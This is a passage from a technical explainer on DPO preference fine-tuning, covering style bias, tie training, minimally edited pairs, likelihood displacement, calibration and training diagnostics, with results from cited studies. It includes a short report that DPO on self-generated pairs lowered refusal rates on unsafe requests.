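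The shared-style assumption is doubtful too. On QuALITY, responses averaged 28 words before DPO and 15 after ordinary DPO at the lower rate, but 200 at the best checkpoint of Style-Debiased DPO. If the style differences had cancelled throughout training, length should have changed much less. The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and the lengths of the rejected responses varied widely. By the end of training, 14% of responses reached the length limit, mostly by repeating a sentence.

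Some of the gain may come from the change in style. The starting model usually gave only an option letter, whereas the new one recalled the story before answering. The new model reliably solved 443 questions that both the starting model and the model trained with ordinary DPO got wrong, and failed on 303 that both got right. For the 443 it solved, the recalled details typically contained the answer.

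For a developer with an answer key, using the model's own correct answers as chosen responses is still the simplest way to avoid the difference in authorship. Reversal could help with questions that the model never gets right. Pairing the model's correct answers to other questions against reference answers could then balance the style.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues also use pairs of equal quality, which they call ties, but they pick the chosen response at random and leave the loss function unchanged. Two correct answers to the coat question, one of 20 words and one of 60, would be a tie that differs in length.

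In the example of five pairs, random labels would make the three style-only pairs contribute nothing on average at the start. The other two would still push towards the chosen style. Ties take effect once the model has begun to prefer one style. Write $m$ for $\beta$ times the margin between the two responses. Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\bigr]$$

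which is lowest when $m$ is zero. Suppose the model has come to favour the short answer and $m$ is 1. If the coin makes the short answer the chosen one, the pair pushes $m$ up with a weight of 0.27. If it makes the long answer the chosen one, the pair pushes $m$ down with a weight of 0.73. Over many ties, the preference for short answers shrinks. A preference for correct answers is unaffected, because the two responses are equally correct.

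Random ties also help with a problem that balancing average lengths can't solve. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen response is better by 3 units and longer by 1, while in the other half it is better by 1 and shorter by 1. The average difference in length is zero. In the approximation that Moya and colleagues use, training pushes $m$ toward 2 for every pair. A weight of 1 on quality and −1 on length achieves this exactly, since 3 − 1 and 1 + 1 are both 2. The model therefore learns to prefer shorter responses despite the overall balance. A developer should compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses separately for blatant and subtle errors.

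Under simplifying assumptions, ties reduce the weight on irrelevant features to at most this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the irrelevant features differ within ordinary pairs and within ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and $\sigma^2$ equals $\lambda_0$, at most 75% of the weight can remain. If $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, the limit falls to 37.5%, so ties with a strong contrast reduce the weight most.

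Moya and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. During training, irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size almost always pointed to the better hotel too. The tests kept that correlation, removed it or reversed it. The table combines figures from the paper and from the researchers' post about it, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*.

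| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more training data, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

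One reader of the post objected that changing the data to weaken a correlation seems like cheating. The researchers replied that ties are an especially easy change to make, because they can reduce reliance on features that nobody has identified. If a developer can measure the feature, such as length, a more direct option is to use pairs in which the correct response is the one with the unwanted feature. The researchers call these aimed preferences and acknowledge that each one is more effective than a tie.

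Finding responses that really are equal is harder. An answer key helps with exam questions, but two responses with the right option can still differ in how sound their reasoning is. The hotel test also measured only which hotel the model chose, not how well it wrote. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced performance in translation and summarisation. They avoided this drop by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with models that give ties their own probability.

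### Choosing which ties to use

If the model already treats the two responses in a tie alike, $m$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the tie. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) uses this observation to get the same benefit from fewer ties. Its simpler rule has four steps.

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs.
2. Calculate $m$ for every candidate tie under that model.
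3. Keep the ties where $m$ is furthest from zero in either direction.
4. Return to the starting model and train it on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties together.

Their other rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features, so it can detect when a tie with a large $m$ points in an unhelpful direction. But it requires the gradient of each tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss, while the simpler rule requires only the response probabilities.

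They tested both rules on a version of the hotel task and on a safety task with emojis. In the safety task, the safe response was always the better one, and during training it usually contained more emojis. They made ties by removing the emojis from a copy of the safe response. The table shows accuracy when the correlation was reversed and the training data included 500 ties.

| Task | Ties picked at random | Ties with the largest $m$ |
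|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

With the simpler rule, 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis did better than 750 random ones. The simpler rule also matched the gradient-based rule on hotels and beat it on emojis, so there seems to be little reason to compute the gradients.

Applying the rule to natural responses would be riskier. Moya, Matlia and colleagues made their ties by changing only irrelevant details, so a large $m$ had to reflect one of those details. Suppose a developer treats two answers to the coat question as a tie because both say A. One works out the price and the other guesses. A well-trained model should give them very different margins, so the rule would select this pair and train the model to remove the difference. The developer should read the ties with the largest $m$ before using them.

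### Pairs that differ in one respect

Another way to limit shortcuts is to make the two responses as similar as possible. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and used its answers as the rejected responses. GPT-4 Turbo then improved each answer with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen response. They also had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same prompts from scratch for comparison. In a third dataset, Llama wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one.

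The table shows how scores on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, changed after ordinary DPO. Word overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either.

| Chosen response | Word overlap | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 |
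| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| The better of two answers by Llama | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in the first two rows, but only the revisions helped. The gaps of 5.6 and 8.2 points are strong evidence against pairing a model's answers with unrelated answers from a better model. These gaps are between scores from the best of 18 checkpoints, but the averages over all 18 show gaps of similar size.

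The revised pairs did no better than pairs Llama wrote entirely by itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report a much larger gain from the revised pairs on the June version, 7.65 points, but they used a different loss that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response. With ordinary DPO, two samples from the same model are cheaper and seem to work at least as well. Word overlap is also a useful check because it needs no training and takes seconds to compute.

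A developer can also control exactly how the two responses in a pair differ. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, wanted GPT-4.1 to stop using Python code as a substitute for mathematical reasoning. They built pairs from about 600 competition problems. To produce the chosen response, the model solved the problem under an instruction to treat code results only as hints. To produce the rejected response, it rewrote part of that solution to rely on code and skip steps. Both responses had the same intermediate and final results, so correctness could not explain why one was preferred.

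They tested the model on 1,000 other problems. The last three rows of the table cover only solutions with the right final answer.

| Measure | Before training | With the instruction, untrained | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 27.0% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| Steps of the reference solution missing | 49.9% | 49.4% | 46.6% |
| Judge prefers it to the original model's solution | – | 52.7% | 58.2% |
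| Step-by-step correctness score | 85.9 | 82.9 | 83.3 |

DPO changed how the model reasoned, which was the only thing the pairs were meant to teach. The model answered six more questions correctly out of 1,000, a gain well within the range of chance. If carefully controlled pairs can teach a way of writing without changing accuracy, pairs built with less control could do the same by accident.

The fall in the last row may be an example. The model wrote the chosen responses under the instruction, which alone lowered the step-by-step score by 3 points. After DPO, the model scored almost as low without the instruction. The cause is uncertain, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues warn that the automatic scorer can misjudge long solutions. But the rejected responses were rewrites of the chosen ones, so any weakness the instruction introduced was probably in both responses of each pair, where a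 classifier comparing them would have missed it.

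## When training makes right answers less likely

A pair with correct labels and no obvious shortcut can still do harm, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose training changes those log-probabilities like this.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −55 |
| Rejected | −60 | −80 |
| Gap | 10 | 25 |

The margin is 25 − 10 = 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20 even though the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response.

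Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured a similar case when they trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on chat preferences. The margin grew by 14.45, but the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 on average, and that of unrelated responses fell by 27.55. On the same data, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B.

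Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as another wording of the right solution. They call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Reasoning problems are especially vulnerable because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses are correct.

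### Why the chosen response falls

Write $a$ and $b$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A DPO update moves the parameters by a small multiple of $a - b$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } |a|^2 - a\cdot b \qquad \text{rejected: } a\cdot b - |b|^2 \qquad \text{margin: } |a-b|^2$$

The margin always grows, but the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $a \cdot b$ exceeds $|a|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected one to be longer. If $|a|$ is 1, $|b|$ is 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, then $a \cdot b$ is 1.6. The log-probability of the chosen response changes by −0.6, that of the rejected one by −2.4 and the margin by 1.8, the same proportions as in the opening example. *ChainPrune* (2026) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and attributes a decline in reasoning after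 DPO to it. Training on other pairs can also make a chosen response less likely.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies two corresponding risks in reinforcement learning: wrong responses that resemble correct ones, and wrong responses to which the model assigns low probability.

### Responses that look alike to the model

Razin and colleagues demonstrated the first risk with single-token responses. The model's task was to answer whether it agreed with a statement. After SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

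| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes", so the displacement was benign.

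The cause is in the model's final layer, which holds a vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the model's internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves that state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). The difference is (1, 1), so the scores change in proportion to −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The score for "Never" falls more than the score for "No", so the margin between them grows, but the score for "Yes" rises.

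For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the internal states at every token of the chosen response to get $S_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $S_l$. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - |S_w|^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition for a fall in the right answer's likelihood, but uses sums of internal states instead of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement, and computing it takes one pass through the data without any training.

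To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a chat dataset and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability.

Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested, in their 2024 paper on DPO-Positive, that displacement comes from pairs of nearly identical texts. If two solutions to the coat question differ only in their numbers and both contain "which leaves", training makes these words more likely in one context and less likely in an almost identical one. The two effects nearly cancel, and a small imbalance determines whether the words become more or less likely overall. The margin also grows slowly, so the pair keeps nearly its full weight for longer.

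Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. They tested chat responses, which usually differ throughout, so the result may not apply to maths solutions that differ by one number. It still means that word overlap is a poor substitute for checking the model's internal states or the log-probabilities themselves.

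Training on self-generated pairs also did serious harm in an experiment meant to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and if only one was a refusal, it was the preferred response. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

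The equivalent for exam questions is a pair in which both answers are right, which happens when a marking script wrongly marks one as incorrect. By analogy, training on such pairs could make a wrong option more likely, which is another reason to check the labels.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that. The length adjustment matters because the raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer.

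Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest scores, so the filter may have worked largely by removing them. A developer who has confirmed that every chosen response is right and every rejected one is wrong has already removed the equivalent pairs, those with two right or two wrong answers, and may gain less from the filter.

### Pushing down responses that were already unlikely

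Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied the second risk in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When training pushes a token down, the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose three tokens have the scores 3, 1 and 0 from the coat example. A gradient step of size 1 that makes token $y$ less likely lowers its score by $1 - p_y$ and raises every other token's score by that token's probability.

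| | Favourite | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| After pushing down the favourite | 80.8% | 14.3% | 4.9% |
| After pushing down the third | 93.2% | 6.1% | 0.8% |

Pushing down the most likely token makes both alternatives more probable. But if training pushes down the third token instead, the second token's probability also falls by nearly half, even though training didn't target it, and the most likely token gains the difference. If the second token was the right one, the model has become more confident in a wrong answer.

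At the first token where two responses differ, the upward push on the chosen token offsets this effect because it acts on the same context as the downward push on the rejected token. Later tokens in the rejected response get only the downward push.

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on several small models and tracked the probability of many kinds of response to 500 prompts. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find what had become more likely, they looked at the most likely next token at each point in the chosen response. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

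This makes borrowed reasoning riskier than a forced answer letter. In answer-first format, a forced C may have a probability of 0.03%, but the two responses usually first differ at the letter, so training also raises the chosen letter's probability there, which offsets the squeeze. The reasons after the forced C are as likely as they would be after a sampled C. A borrowed argument can have unlikely tokens throughout, and for most of them nothing offsets the downward push. This is only an inference from the mechanism, since no experiment has compared the two.

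*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that self-generated rejected responses reduce squeezing because the model assigns them higher probability. Squeezing can still occur, because even a likely response becomes unlikely after enough training against it. Mouiche and Bahi therefore multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate, a factor that shrinks towards zero as the response's average token probability drops below about 10%. The table compares this gate with other methods on Pythia-410M.

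| Method | Margin | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO, which aims for a fixed margin | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO, which ties log-ratios to a target | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ren and Sutherland proposed the method in the second row, which uses SFT to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO pushes them down. In their own test, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time after four passes. But SFT on wrong answers would teach the model those answers, so the method suits chat better than exam questions.

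The gate looks promising, but there is little evidence that it improves answers. Judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons on only 30 chat prompts.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

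Pang and colleagues used this loss with $\alpha = 1$ in every round of their GSM8K experiment. They also tested training without the term, using the pairs from the first round.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

The term added 11.3 points, far more than chance would explain. The chosen responses lost probability without it and gained probability with it.

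This doesn't prove that preventing displacement caused the whole gain, because the term is itself a form of SFT. SFT alone gained 9.6 points and DPO alone gained 6.2, which together come close to the 17.5 points from the combined loss. But DPO after SFT scored 4.9 points below SFT alone. DPO seems to have undone some of what the model had learned from SFT, and training on both at once avoided this.

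The term is weak at first compared with DPO. For a 200-token chosen response, it gives each token a weight of 0.005, while DPO's weight starts at 0.05. DPO's weight falls as the margin grows, and the two weights are equal at a margin of about 29.

Even with an SFT term, training may increase the margin almost entirely by making the rejected response less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines an SFT term with length-normalised DPO. The chosen reward (a scaled log-ratio) stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected reward fell to −14.2.

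DPO-Positive, the method that Pal and colleagues introduced, penalises the model only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. It replaces the margin in the loss with

$$\Delta - \lambda \max\bigl(0, -h_\theta(y_w)\bigr)$$

In the opening example, $h_\theta(y_w)$ is −5, so the expression equals $15 - 5\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$ this is −10, and the loss is 1.31 instead of 0.20. For any $\lambda$ above 3, the change in the example raises the loss above its value before training.

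DPO-Positive does not fix every problem with DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests both methods on three responses, with 50 comparisons between the two worse ones and five for each of the other two pairs. Both methods ranked the best response last, with DPO giving it a probability of 21% and DPO-Positive 30%. The test is artificial, but the result is a reason to balance the number of pairs per wrong option.

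Making smaller and fewer updates also limits the damage. A lower learning rate helped on Yamamoto and Kawahara's story questions, but Mouiche and Bahi used the same low rate, 0.0000005, and still saw large falls over five or six passes. Ren and Sutherland's improved model had its largest lead over ordinary DPO after four passes, and that lead had shrunk by the sixth.

Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000007 and did not compare it with others. They chose when to stop by testing checkpoints on 1,000 held-out training questions, then retrained for the same number of steps with those questions included.

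### Is ranking the wrong objective?

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that ranking is unsuited to reasoning. In creative writing it is enough for one response to be better than another, but a solution is right or wrong, and the model should become more likely to write the right one. They replace the DPO loss with two separate terms:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta h_\theta(y_w)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(-\beta h_\theta(y_l)\bigr)$$

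By the end of the opening example, DPO's weight on both responses has fallen to 0.18 times $\beta$ because the margin is already large. With separate terms, the weight on the chosen response rises to 0.62 times $\beta$ because its probability has dropped, while the weight on the rejected response falls to 0.12 times $\beta$. Training then works mainly to raise the chosen response's probability.

Lin and Han tested this on Qwen3-8B with about 4,000 pairs. The model wrote the wrong solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected each one with as few changes as possible. Lin and Han's preferred version also shifts the threshold in both terms by a running average of the rewards.

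| Loss | Six maths benchmarks | Connect4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 10.9% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 31.8% |
| Separate terms | 51.5% | 31.1% |
| Separate terms with a shifted threshold | 52.1% | 36.0% |

The 5.2-point gap between DPO and the last row is barely significant by the earlier rule of thumb. The experiment makes a good case against ordinary DPO on minimally edited pairs, but ranking doesn't always fail at reasoning. DPO tripled the score on Connect4, a board game absent from the training data, and Pang and colleagues gained 6.2 points on GSM8K with ordinary DPO.

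### How similar the two responses should be

Wrong answers that are plausible and share wording with the right ones leave the model fewer shortcuts, but they can also increase displacement, in which training makes right answers less likely. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from experiments that change only the loss or only the pairs.

Lin and Han kept the improved loss and changed the pairs. With 2,000 minimally edited pairs, the model scored 49.0% in maths. With 2,000 pairs in which Gemini had written the correct solution from scratch, it scored 44.1%, below its starting point. Limiting how much an edited solution could differ from the original raised the score from 50.2% to 52.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. On one benchmark, their revised pairs helped much more with a loss that explicitly raises the probability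 of the chosen response.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, made one reinforcement learning update per maths question and measured how much more likely the right answers became. The smallest improvements came on questions where the wrong answers were almost right, or were right but in the wrong format. Removing the penalty on wrong answers entirely lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but reducing it only on the tokens that did most to make right answers less likely improved accuracy.

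*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for using pairs with larger differences. A model graded the reasoning in pairs written by a strong and a weak model, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500. But a large gap in quality doesn't require a large difference in wording. *DCRM* proposes selecting pairs with a large gap in reward and small differences in text and log-probability.

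Lee and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs covering every combination of right and wrong answers from one smaller model. Average maths accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even the reverse improved on the starting model. Much of the gain in such experiments may therefore have little to do with whether the final answer is right, and a rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model has learned from its mistakes.

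These results favour similar pairs, as long as the loss keeps the chosen response likely. The case for them is much weaker with ordinary DPO. A developer can find out which pairs work better for a particular model with four short training runs, using similar and dissimilar pairs, each with and without the likelihood term. All four runs should use verified labels and the same questions.

### Confidence after DPO

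DPO can also make a model overconfident. Suppose the right option starts 1 unit of log-probability ahead of a wrong one, which gives it 73% of their combined probability. Increasing that lead by 10 units raises the share to 99.998%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is still 0.31, so training continues to widen the gap.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, March 2026) compared DPO with other methods on Qwen3-4B. The rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label for classification questions and an empty string for GSM8K and TriviaQA.

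They evaluated confidence with two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
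| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Calibration error fell after DPO, but Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, because the model remained overconfident. Even in the second-least confident tenth of its answers to one set of yes/no questions, average confidence was 100% and accuracy was 76%.

The fall in AUROC is weak evidence about the effect of random wrong labels, because nearly all of it comes from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On the four classification tasks, average AUROC barely changed, from 0.795 to 0.791, while accuracy rose by 5.5 points. The results therefore show that DPO did not improve the model's ability to recognise its mistakes on these tasks, while SFT did, but they don't show how plausible, self-generated errors would affect confidence.

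### What to log during training

The loss and the margin can both improve while the model gets worse, so the developer needs other measurements. The most useful are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, plotted separately for pairs held out from training. Software often reports them as rewards, which are log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen reward of −0.5 means the response has lost 5 units of log-probability.

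| What to log | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | It falls steadily | Add a likelihood term or stop earlier |
| Rejected log-probability | It keeps falling long after accuracy has levelled off | Stop, or reduce the push on unlikely responses |
| Held-out accuracy, answer-first and reasoning-first | One format improves and the other gets worse | Check the pairs for the weaker format, especially borrowed ones |
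| Output length and the share of responses at the limit | Either changes sharply | Compare lengths within pairs and look for repetition |
| Calibration error and AUROC | Confidence rises faster than accuracy | Stop earlier, or finish with SFT on the model's own correct answers |

A fall in the chosen log-probability is a reason to investigate, but the displacement may be harmless. An answer key makes this easy to check. In answer-first format, the developer can read the probability of each option from the model. In reasoning-first format, they can sample several solutions per question and count how many are right. If the chosen solutions become less likely but the share of right answers rises, the model has probably moved to other correct solutions.

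Small differences in accuracy between checkpoints may be due to chance. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions, a difference has to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, or about 2.5 points under the earlier rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The developer should also keep separate questions for the final test, because the best checkpoint's score is inflated on the questions used to pick it.
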